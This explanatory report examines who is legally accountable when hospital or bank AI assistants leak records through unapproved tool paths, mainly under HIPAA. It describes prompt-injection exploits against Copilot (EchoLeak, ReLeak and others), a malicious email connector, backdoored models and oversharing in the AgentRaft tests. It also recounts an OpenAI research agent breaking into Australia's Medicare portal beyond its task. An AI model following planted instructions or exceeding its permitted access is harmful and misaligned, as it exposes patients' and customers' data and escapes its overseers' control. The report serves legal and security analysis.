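# Who is accountable when a clinical or financial AI assistant leaks data through a hidden tool path

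## The companies behind an assistant and what it means to be accountable

Hospitals, banks and other organisations now use AI assistants to work with confidential records. These assistants are built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. An assistant can read a patient's chart or a customer's account history, and it can also use tools, which are outside functions such as web search, email or a database. Sometimes records leave the organisation through a hidden tool path, meaning a tool that nobody there approved, knew about or could see. Several companies will have contributed to the software, and which of them is accountable for the leak depends on laws that mostly predate it.

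*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 incident in which a meeting assistant made by Otter joined a meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed the doctors' discussion of seven patients, then emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No hacker was involved, and the software did what people use a meeting assistant for. It is hard to say who is accountable to the seven patients, because the hospital held the meeting, Otter made the software, the assistant got in through someone's calendar, and some company's language model presumably wrote the summary.

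### How a tool call works

The model in an assistant only produces text, so other software has to open databases or send emails for it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, lists the parts that surround the model: standing instructions, memory, a capacity for planning, tools, and protocols, which are shared standards for exchanging messages with tools. The best-known protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

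Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant whether a patient can safely start a new antibiotic.

1. The assistant's software bundles the question with its standing instructions and a list of the available tools, each with a short description, and sends the bundle to the model.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a piece of text naming one tool and the inputs for it. Here it names the record lookup and gives the patient's number.
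3. The software carries out the call. A connector, the code that links the assistant to the tool, passes the request to the hospital's records system and brings back the chart.
4. The software adds the chart to the bundle and sends everything to the model again. The chart mentions a blood thinner, so the model returns another tool call, this time a web search on how the two drugs interact.
5. The search results go into the bundle too, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

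Step 4 deserves close attention because anything already in the bundle can end up in the inputs of the next call. A web search, for example, sends its query to whoever runs the search engine. A query with only two drug names does no harm, but if it also includes the patient's name and kidney disease, the hospital has told a search company about a patient. The pharmacist, who may see only the final answer, has no particular reason to suspect this. The search results also go into the same bundle as the pharmacist's request, so an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page can steer the next call.

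IMDA distinguishes an assistant's action-space (the tools and transactions open to it) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself when and how to act). For leaks, neglecting the action-space seems to me a mistake, though people tend to worry about autonomy.

An assistant that needs human approval for every step can still leak records if the person approves a search without reading the query. If the assistant has no route to outside systems, it cannot send records to them, even if it plans its own steps.

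### Four parties, sometimes fewer companies

A clinical or financial AI assistant involves four parties. The *deploying firm* is the hospital, bank or other organisation that uses the assistant on its records. The *assistant builder* combines a model, instructions and tools into the product. The *model vendor* supplies the language model, usually as an online service, so even in normal use the assistant sends records outside the firm whenever it passes them to the model. The *tool operator* runs a tool that the assistant calls, such as a search engine or a customer database.

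IMDA describes almost the same chain but adds end users (the staff or customers who type the requests) at the far end, and warns that having so many actors can diffuse accountability. The chain can also include more than four actors. Singapore had updated the framework by June 2026, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that the update distinguishes platform providers from system providers and app developers. For instance, a start-up might build a hospital assistant on a large cloud company's platform, and the two would then share the builder's role.

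More often, one company probably holds several roles. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and 29% had tools they had developed themselves. The figures total more than 100% because many hospitals use several sources. A records company that sells an assistant is both its builder and the operator of the tool that looks up charts. Richwine and colleagues suspect that most hospitals that develop their own tools adapt commercial models, for example by writing prompts. A hospital that does this is also an assistant builder.

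Two invented cases make the roles easier to follow.

In the **hospital case**, a hospital in the United States gives its ward staff an assistant that can read 4,000 patients' records, search the web and send email. The hospital bought the assistant from a clinical-software company. That company switched on web search so staff could check drug guidance, and the hospital has never dealt with the search company.

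In the **bank case**, a bank with customers in the United States, the European Union and Britain runs a service assistant that answers their questions about charges and payments. The assistant reads account histories through a connector to the bank's customer database, which another company hosts.

| Party | Hospital case | Bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | The hospital | The bank |
| Assistant builder | The clinical-software company | A customer-service software company |
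| Model vendor | An AI company that supplies the model online | An AI company that supplies the model online |
| Tool operator | The search company and the email provider | The company that hosts the customer database and supplies the connector |

### Accountable to whom

The assistant itself cannot be held legally responsible, since it has no money and nobody can sue it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, takes the same position in its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the regulators' usual term for software that plans and acts through tools. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the report: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". Responsibility therefore falls on the companies, but the meaning of "accountable" depends on who is asking.

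A *regulator* checks whether an organisation followed the rules that apply to it. It can investigate, order changes and in many cases impose a fine, often without proof of harm. Three bodies of rules matter most here. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is a United States law that sets privacy and security rules for health providers, health insurers and the companies that handle identifiable health information for them. The GDPR, the General Data Protection Regulation, is the European Union's law on how organisations of almost every kind use personal data, and Britain has its own version. The financial vendor rules are a mix of laws and supervisory guidance under which a bank or other financial firm must vet and monitor its outside suppliers and remains responsible for the work they do for it.

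Financial regulators can also hold individuals accountable. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said the regulator would hold bosses responsible through two existing sets of rules. The senior managers regime makes named executives answerable for their part of the business, and the consumer duty requires firms to put customers' interests first. Regulation may also extend to technology suppliers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a technology company could fall within financial regulation once its product can arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment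 decisions for consumers. As described, the assistant in the bank case only answers questions, so its builder probably falls outside financial regulation, and the FCA would hold the bank accountable.

The *injured person* wants compensation. To get it, a patient whose diagnosis has reached a stranger usually has to find a legal right against a particular company and show a kind of harm the law recognises. In the hospital case, the patient has probably never heard of the assistant builder, let alone the model vendor, and has signed nothing with either.

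A company that breaks a contractual promise about security or confidentiality may be accountable to the *other party to the contract*. The hospital may have a claim against the builder, and the builder against the model vendor. IMDA advises deploying organisations to cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment where gaps remain. It also suggests checking whether the supplier's product logs tool calls. Without such a log, a hospital may be unable to show which call sent the record out or whose tool received it.

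Contracts shift costs between the companies that sign them, but they have little effect on anyone else. If a regulator fines the hospital, the hospital owes the fine regardless of its contract with the builder, though the contract may let it recover some of the cost. Liability for a single leak can therefore differ depending on who is making the claim. Suppose the assistant in the hospital case puts a patient's name and diagnosis into a web search, and nobody misuses them. A regulator could still penalise the hospital, but the patient might recover nothing because they have no loss to show. Whether the builder owes the hospital anything could depend on the wording of one clause in their contract.

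In general statements, regulators and their advisers put the deploying firm first. IMDA writes that organisations "remain accountable" for the behaviour of the systems they deploy. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a global survey on AI in financial services, reports that there is unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over accountability, and that an established regulatory standard places accountability and liability on the financial firms. The ICO more broadly holds organisations responsible for the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate", which covers the company that builds an assistant as well as the hospital that uses it. This wording does not specify how to divide responsibility between them, and the ICO lists the difficulty of working out who is a controller and who is a processor as a new risk. Under the GDPR, a controller decides how to use personal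 data and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

### How common these assistants are

No survey independent of the vendors seems to have counted the hospital assistants that call tools. The nearest good figures come from Richwine and colleagues, who used a survey of 2,203 American hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, compared with 32% in an earlier study of 2024 data. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, at 73%, while 32% had a chatbot for patients. The figure most relevant to the hospital case is probably the 61% of hospitals that had generative AI integrated with their electronic health records. Much of that software probably only summarises charts, but it already has access to the records, and adding web search or email is a much smaller step than getting that access was.

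Finance has a more direct count, from a survey that the Bank of England ran jointly with the FCA. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the survey, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported its results in October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, the survey's term for assistants that act through tools. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the term can be confusing in discussions of liability. Only 2% gave them broad autonomy, while 46% let them carry out actions within preset rules. Automated communication with customers, as in the bank case, was in use at 16% of the firms, or 34% counting planned deployments. The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, so these figures describe only the firms that answered. Cambridge Judge Business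 School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that 52% of financial firms worldwide are at least experimenting with agentic AI.

The low autonomy figure is less reassuring about leaks than it looks, because an AI system can look up an account and pass the result to a connected service while following preset rules. Firms' knowledge of their suppliers matters more. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of Financial Times coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Although 94% of the firms that completed the questionnaire had a firmwide AI policy, DIGIT reported that only about half tested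 their systems for leaks.

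## How records leave through a tool path nobody approved

Records can leave through an assistant's tools by at least six routes, and the company best placed to notice or prevent the leak depends on the route. Even without an attacker, a built-in feature can send data to an outside service, or the assistant can pass on more than its task requires. In the other four routes, an attacker plants an instruction, supplies a malicious tool, tampers with the model or steals a connector's credentials. The hospital or bank may not know at first which of these has happened, because the assistant can seem to work normally.

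### A built-in feature calls an outside service

In the pharmacist's case, the assistant takes in the question and the patient's chart, then sends a web query to the search company. Translation and transcription features can work the same way. Depending on the vendor's terms, the hospital's agreement with the builder may not cover these services.

The pharmacist sees the answer and perhaps some links. The builder can usually see more, because its software carries out the tool call and can keep a copy of each query. But some model vendors run the search on their own servers. The call then never passes through the builder's software, so the builder may have less to show the hospital afterwards.

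The builder has the easiest remedy. It can leave web search off until a customer asks for it, or strip names and record numbers from each query. The hospital can also turn the feature off, if the product has a setting for it and someone at the hospital knows to look. An assistant that the hospital approved in January may have gained web search by June, because online software can be updated without anyone reinstalling it.

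The Otter incident at the Ontario hospital mostly belongs here, since the leak came from the product's ordinary features.

### A planted instruction sends data out

Because the model receives outside text together with the user's request, it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An attacker can plant instructions in an email, document or web page. If the model reads that text while answering an innocent question, it can send private data to an address the attacker controls.

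The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with Microsoft's email, document and chat software. Aim Security found it in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies published details in June. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker only had to send the target an email, even if the target never opened it. When the target later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot would retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and send information from earlier chats to the attacker's server.

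EchoLeak got past the defences Microsoft had built, which included a filter to recognise planted instructions and a policy restricting where Copilot could send data. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend several further limits, such as separating outside text from the user's request and restricting access according to where text came from.

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as critical and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A hospital using Copilot could have done little about the flaw, because Microsoft controlled the software.

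Similar flaws kept turning up in 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, covers one from March that could have let an attacker obtain information over a network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after publication. Researchers gave names to the later ones:

| Flaw in Copilot | Found by | What the attacker needed | Microsoft's fix |
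|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | An email, which the user need not open | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | One click by the user | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | A crafted link | August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Cato AI Labs | An email, which the user need not open | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

Accounts of SearchLeak disagree about how serious it was. TechRadar reported that it could expose a victim's inbox and stored files, and that Microsoft rated it 10 out of 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) put Microsoft's score at 6.5, or medium, and attributed the word "critical" to Varonis. The lower score seems more plausible because it comes with a reason: the victim had to click. A bank deciding how urgently to respond would have had to work from the same conflicting reports.

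Varonis found CoSnitch partly by asking Copilot questions about itself. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the attack also tampered with Copilot's persistent memory, so its effects could presumably outlast a single conversation. The flaw affected both the personal and business versions of Copilot, according to *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

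Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published the newest set of attacks on 3 December for the security company Cato Networks. The company knows of no exploitation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Copilot can run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and the documentation described a block on traffic leaving it. The block failed, but a bank that had read the documentation would have had good reason to believe that data could not leave that way.

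In all these cases Microsoft both built the assistant and ran the email and file tools, so it could stop the leaks. A firm deploying Copilot could only reduce the damage by limiting which mailboxes and folders it could read. A smaller company building hospital assistants would have the same responsibility, probably with fewer outside researchers looking for its mistakes.

The lack of known exploitation is less reassuring than it sounds, because victims would notice almost nothing in an attack that needs no click. Whether a firm must report a flaw that nobody seems to have used is a separate legal question.

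### A tool is malicious, or becomes so after approval

A connector is a program, and anyone can publish one. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,675 tools from MCP.so, one of the largest marketplaces for tools that assistants can use. A hospital or the builder of its assistant may test a connector, find that it works and approve it. The publisher can then release a new version that still works but also copies the data to someone else.

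This happened in 2025 with postmark-mcp, a connector that let assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. An independent developer, not Postmark, had published it under that name. In September the security company Koi Security reported that, after several harmless versions, an update had begun secretly copying every email to an address linked to the developer, while the emails still arrived as usual. The developer withdrew the package after Koi asked about it, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed. Koi could only estimate, from download counts, how many organisations were affected.

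The assistant had good reason to send this tool the data. Because the tool sent the right email, neither the user nor the model had reason to notice that it also sent a copy to another address. The mail account's log would probably have shown the extra address if anyone had looked.

Whoever installed the connector had the best chance of stopping the leak, by staying on the version it had reviewed and refusing automatic updates. In the hospital case that would be the clinical-software company, and the model vendor could have done very little. Reviewing a tool once is not enough, and Lin and colleagues concede that their own method for tracing data between tools must be repeated when tools change.

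### Someone tampers with the model before download

Some builders run a downloaded model on their own computers instead of paying for an online service, often to keep records in-house. But someone may have altered the model before the builder got it, so that it passes ordinary tests and then makes an unwanted tool call in circumstances the attacker chose. That call can send out patient records while looking like any other tool call. Researchers at Anthropic and other organisations showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour trained into a model can survive later safety training.

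Checking the model's answers may therefore reveal nothing, but the tool call still has to pass through the builder's software, where the builder can log it and refuse any destination not on an approved list. These controls matter more than usual on this route because no model vendor is running the service or watching for abuse. Whoever downloaded the model has taken over much of that job, and the person who altered it may be anonymous.

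No hospital or bank appears to have reported a leak through an unapproved tool path. The risk probably applies to only a minority of American hospitals, since Richwine and colleagues suspect that most hospitals developing their own tools adapt commercial models.

### The assistant passes on more than the task needs

An assistant can also leak records while doing what its user asked. Lin and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send an outside auditor the payment date and amount from a transaction record. The assistant opens the record, which also contains the card number and security code, and emails those as well.

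Their definition of this "data over-exposure" compares four sets of data. $D_{total}$ is everything the assistant retrieved, and $D_{trans}$ is the part of it that went to a third party. $D_{int}$ is what the user meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is anything else that the task could not do without. The over-exposed data are then

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

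The definition covers retrieved data that reached a third party although the user had not asked to share them and the task did not need them. General consent in a service's terms does not count as asking. Components that work only on the user's behalf do not count as third parties, so the definition would not normally cover records that the assistant passes to its model vendor. The study therefore addresses only part of the problem for a hospital that is also worried about the vendor.

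The test method, AgentRaft, has three stages:

1. It maps which tools can supply data to which others, and picks out paths that run from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data to a third party.
2. It writes realistic requests that should lead an assistant down each path. Each request specifies which fields the user wants to share, so the rest of the record serves as a test of restraint.
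3. It records what the assistant sends. Three language models then vote on whether the task needed each extra field.

Lin and colleagues first tried the method on four assistants they had built. It flagged 319 of 474 paths, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of those, a precision of 92.48%. They then tested five existing assistants: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. All five used the same simulated tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers used five requests for each path, and in 2,337 of 2,370 tests the assistant followed the intended path at least once.

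Over-exposure occurred in 759 of the 2,337 tests, or 32.48%. A test counted if even one of its five requests led to over-exposure, so the rate per request is lower, at 2,896 of 11,009 successful runs, or about 26%. When an assistant overshared, nearly 80% of the fields it sent were unnecessary. Some were login secrets or customers' personal details in bulk.

The researchers designed every request to send something to a third party and used invented records, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of everyday requests leak data. No hospital or bank took part, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are mainly programming tools that would normally run on their own makers' models. Over-exposure affected 44% of tests in the office-collaboration setting, which is closest to a hospital assistant that reads files and sends messages, but about 10% in data analysis.

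The comparison between assistants is more useful for working out who could prevent this. All five used the same model and tools, so differences should mostly reflect how each builder designed its product, including how much retrieved text the software keeps and forwards. Claude Code overshared in 11.67% of requests, Codex in 33.60%, and the other three in between. Builders therefore have a good deal of control over oversharing, though none of the five eliminated it.

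Tool operators could limit leaks by returning only the fields an assistant asks for instead of the whole record. The deploying firm could require the assistant to show staff each message before sending it, but if they don't read it, a leak may go unnoticed until the auditor opens the email.

### Someone steals the credentials stored for a connector

A connector often uses a token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password, to access the systems it links to. A thief who copies the token can usually use it from another computer, without the security code that a person logging in would have to enter. The thief can then take any records the token gives access to, without sending anything to the assistant.

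Attackers used this route against Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to its clients' Salesforce accounts, where they keep records of their own customers. Between 8 and 18 August 2025 the attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from those accounts. Google's threat researchers published a warning later that month and estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Several security companies, including Cloudflare and Zscaler, confirmed that the attackers had taken data from them.

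The attackers also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, later traced the theft to an intrusion into Salesloft's systems that had begun months earlier.

Salesforce's logs could show each customer that Drift was reading its records, but Drift had permission to read them, so a customer would have had to notice an unusual amount or timing to detect the theft. Salesloft was best placed to prevent the theft because it stored the tokens. Its customers could have limited the loss by giving Drift access to fewer records, and Salesforce could cut off the connection once it knew about the theft.

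In the bank case, the company that hosts the customer database also supplies the connector, and it could lose a token in the same way. The bank might test its assistant thoroughly for planted instructions without detecting this risk. Those tests would also have missed postmark-mcp, since neither attack required fooling a language model.

### When no contract links the parties: Australia's Medicare portal

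On all six routes, a deploying firm has chosen to use an assistant on its records. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had made no such choice when an OpenAI assistant reached its non-public data in June 2026. OpenAI was running the assistant for an internal evaluation, so it was the model vendor, builder and deploying firm at once. No contract linked it to the agency.

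Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the assistant, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the assistant tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

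The assistant also interacted with the websites of Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, according to Robinson's *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

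OpenAI held the records of what its assistant did, so it could have seen the break-in first, but it documented the incident only in August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public, whereas a contract would normally name someone to call. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

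Officials responded with a review and then with plans for new law. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) announced a rapid review with four other bodies, including Services Australia itself. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties for AI companies and whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 29 September 2026).

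On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it. The government's announcement went further. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the new rules would require AI companies to report security breaches and allow independent checks of their most advanced models. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that did not comply. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

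The criminal law is less settled. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model and does not take reasonable steps to stop it causing harm. That wording fits OpenAI's position in the Medicare case, but it would apparently not cover a hospital or assistant builder that connected another company's model to a leaking tool.

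## Which companies HIPAA binds when an assistant handles patient records

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no contract with the agency whose data its assistant took. Companies that supply an American hospital can likewise hold patient records that no contract covers. HIPAA may still bind them, depending on what each company does with the records and for whom.

### The business associate test

HIPAA applies to *covered entities*, meaning health insurers, most health providers and the clearinghouses that convert billing data from one format to another. It also applies to their *business associates*. Under 45 CFR 160.103, that term includes any outside person or company that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information (PHI) on behalf of a covered entity, for work such as billing, data analysis or managing a practice. Lawyers and consultants also count if their work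 for a hospital involves PHI, but the hospital's own staff do not.

PHI is health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably do so, even without a name. In June 2026 staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered radiology data into AI tools against the institution's policy. The data included medical record numbers but no names or contact details, according to 葉 (2026), *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, a Chinese summary of American reports. The simpler of HIPAA's two methods for making data anonymous requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including medical record numbers. A web search that contains a record number and a diagnosis is therefore also PHI.

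A company can meet HIPAA's definition of a business associate without signing a contract, and without reading or wanting the information it handles. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the HIPAA regulations, made this explicit in its *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013). A company becomes a business associate, and its legal exposure begins, as soon as it handles protected health information (PHI) on a covered entity's behalf. HIPAA requires a written contract, the business associate agreement (BAA), but the relationship exists even if no one has signed one.

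Business associates used to answer mostly to the hospitals and insurers that hired them, under their contracts. Congress changed this in the HITECH Act of 2009, and the 2013 rule put the change into effect by making business associates directly liable for many of HIPAA's requirements. HHS estimated that the provisions on agreements would affect 250,000 to 500,000 business associates.

A missing BAA therefore makes things worse for both the hospital and the vendor. The law firm Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) advises that a hospital generally breaks the rules if it gives PHI to an AI vendor without a BAA, whatever the purpose, and that the parties must sign one before the vendor gets access. The vendor may use PHI only as its agreement permits, so without one it may lawfully do very little with the data.

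In the hospital case, the test gives clear results for every company except the search company:

| Company | What it does with PHI | Status under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Creates and keeps the charts | Covered entity |
| The clinical-software company (assistant builder) | Receives charts and passes them to the model and tools | Business associate |
| The model vendor | Receives chart text with each request | Business associate, as the builder's subcontractor |
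| The email provider | Stores messages that contain PHI | Business associate |
| The search company | Receives queries, some of which contain PHI | Open to argument |

The model vendor meets the test even if it deletes each request right after answering, because receiving the chart is enough. The table is for a builder that runs the assistant on its own or rented computers. If the hospital installed the software on its own machines and the builder had no access to them, the builder would no longer meet the test.

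### The chain of subcontractors

The hospital has probably signed a business associate agreement (BAA) only with the assistant's builder, and HIPAA doesn't require it to sign one with any company further down the chain. Under the 2013 rule, a subcontractor is a company to which a business associate delegates a function, activity or service. A subcontractor that handles protected health information (PHI) in doing that work becomes a business associate too. The hospital must obtain "satisfactory assurances" from the builder that it will protect the records. The builder must obtain them from the model vendor, the model vendor from the cloud company whose computers run the model, and so on, "no matter how far" the information travels.

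A subcontractor cannot receive broader permission to use PHI than the company that hired it has. If the hospital's BAA bars the builder from using charts to improve its products, the builder cannot let the model vendor train on them. Holland & Hart adds that a business associate generally may not do anything with PHI that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital to do.

The builder may have added a company to this chain by switching on web search. If the search company is a subcontractor, the builder needed a business associate agreement (BAA) with it, and the hospital did not. If the hospital's own IT staff connected the tool through a settings page, the hospital needed the BAA instead, because it was dealing with the search company directly. An investigator would therefore have to know who turned the feature on, which the hospital may not have recorded.

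The hospital deals directly only with the builder, and HIPAA does not oblige a builder to give its customers a list of subcontractors, although a hospital can demand one in the BAA. A hospital that learns of a serious violation by the builder must take reasonable steps to end it, and must end the contract if those steps fail and leaving is feasible. That duty applies only once the hospital knows of the violation, but HIPAA's Security Rule separately requires the hospital to assess the risks to its electronic records. A hospital that never asked where its assistant sends data would have trouble showing that it had done this properly. Whether HHS can also penalise the hospital for the builder's own failure depends largely on how much control the hospital had over the builder.

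### Carriers and cloud storage

A postal service that delivers medical records is not a business associate, and neither is an internet provider that transmits them. HHS calls such companies "conduits" because they move information without looking at it, except occasionally when delivery requires it.

HHS interprets the conduit exception narrowly. *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”*, its official answer about cloud service providers, limits the exception to services that only transmit PHI, including any temporary storage that transmission involves. A company that stores records for a hospital is a business associate even if the records are encrypted and the company does not have the key. A provider that both stores and transmits PHI for the same customer cannot claim the exception for the transmission.

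HIPAA imposes privacy duties even on a storage company that cannot read the records it holds. The law's security requirements also cover whether records stay accurate and available, and a company can lose or corrupt files that it cannot read. HHS explains that a storage company has more persistent access to the records than a carrier does. This guidance does not have the force of law, but it follows the position in the 2013 rule, which HHS adopted after public comment.

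HIPAA's conduit exception probably covers very few of the companies involved in running an assistant. A service that passes encrypted tool calls between an assistant and a tool and keeps no copy might qualify. If it logs the calls so its engineers can trace faults, it is storing PHI for a purpose other than delivery. The model vendor cannot qualify, because it works on the chart to produce an answer. A promise to retain nothing would reduce the damage from a leak but would not make the vendor eligible.

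According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investor newsletter, HHS's Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026 removed telecommunications relay services from the definition of a business associate, so hospitals need no BAA with them. These services help deaf and hard-of-hearing people make phone calls by conveying what each side says, so they handle the content of conversations. A search company or model vendor that wanted the same treatment would presumably need its own express exclusion.

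### A search company that receives a diagnosis

HIPAA does not restrict a web query from the pharmacist's assistant that mentions kidney disease but identifies nobody. If the query includes the patient's name, the search company receives PHI. The remaining question is whether the company received that PHI *on behalf of* the hospital or the builder.

One can reasonably argue that the builder has delegated part of its job to the search company, because it uses the search service to answer clinical questions, which is what the hospital hired it to do. But the search company offers the same service to everyone and never agreed to do work involving anyone's patients. If a doctor typed a patient's name and diagnosis into a public search page, most lawyers would probably call this an improper disclosure to an outsider, and would not say that the search company had begun working for the hospital.

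The closest official guidance concerns tracking tools, code that reports visitors' activity on a website to an outside company. In a 2022 bulletin, HHS said that such a company is a business associate if it receives PHI on a hospital's behalf. HHS also said that a promise by the company to remove identifying details before saving the data was not enough. In 2024, a federal court in Texas struck down the part of the bulletin about people browsing a hospital's public pages, whose visits may have nothing to do with their own health. That doubt does not arise when an assistant's query names a patient and a disease.

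Whether a search service counts as a subcontractor may depend on how the builder obtained it. A company that sells searches to the builder under a commercial contract looks like one, but the argument is much weaker, if it holds at all, for a company whose free public page the assistant visits.

Whether the search company is a business associate or an outsider makes little difference to the hospital and the builder. Without a BAA, the disclosure was improper either way, and the builder also went beyond what its own agreement permits. The hospital cannot rely on the pharmacist having been treating a patient, because, as Holland & Hart explain, a legitimate treatment purpose does not remove the need for a BAA with a vendor. The distinction matters more to the search company, which must protect the query and is accountable to HHS if it is a business associate. If it is an outsider, it has no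 HIPAA duties, and other laws and its own privacy policy determine what it may do with the patient's name.

### A tool operator that does not know

If the builder also connects a translation service for discharge letters without telling its operator that the text comes from a hospital, the operator may think it is translating ordinary business documents. It is still probably a business associate from the first letter it translates, because the definition does not require it to know that it is handling patient information.

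Under HHS's 2016 guidance for cloud companies, a company that discovers it is holding PHI must start complying with HIPAA, securely return the data, or destroy them if the customer agrees. It has a defence if it corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it, and HHS can extend that period. The defence is not available if the company's ignorance resulted from wilful neglect. The regulation that creates the defence, 45 CFR 160.410, applies to business associates generally, not only cloud companies.

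Much therefore depends on what the operator should have noticed. A translation service that receives hundreds of discharge letters a day from one customer would struggle to argue that it didn't expect patient records, whereas a company that finds one patient's name among millions of requests has a much better case. Some operators' terms of service forbid customers to send PHI. Such a ban may help show that the operator had no reason to expect patient records, but it cannot by itself change the operator's status under HIPAA, which depends on what the operator does.

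The defence protects the operator but not the company that built the assistant and sent the letters. That company knew the letters contained protected health information and had to obtain a business associate agreement before connecting the service.

The developer of postmark-mcp, the connector that secretly copied emails, was not working for the organisations whose messages it took. A developer who did the same to a hospital would therefore not be a business associate, though HIPAA's criminal provisions and computer-crime laws might still apply.

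### A model on the hospital's own servers

If a hospital instead downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model's publisher has supplied only software. HHS has long advised that selling or providing software does not make a company a business associate if it has no access to PHI. The publisher is in the same position as the maker of a spreadsheet program that the hospital uses for patient lists.

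The software's publisher can go without a BAA only while no PHI reaches it. It needs one if the software sends it error reports that include the text of a request, or if its support engineer can see charts when logging in to fix a fault. If the hospital rents its computers from a cloud company, as many would, that company would be a business associate under the guidance on encrypted storage.

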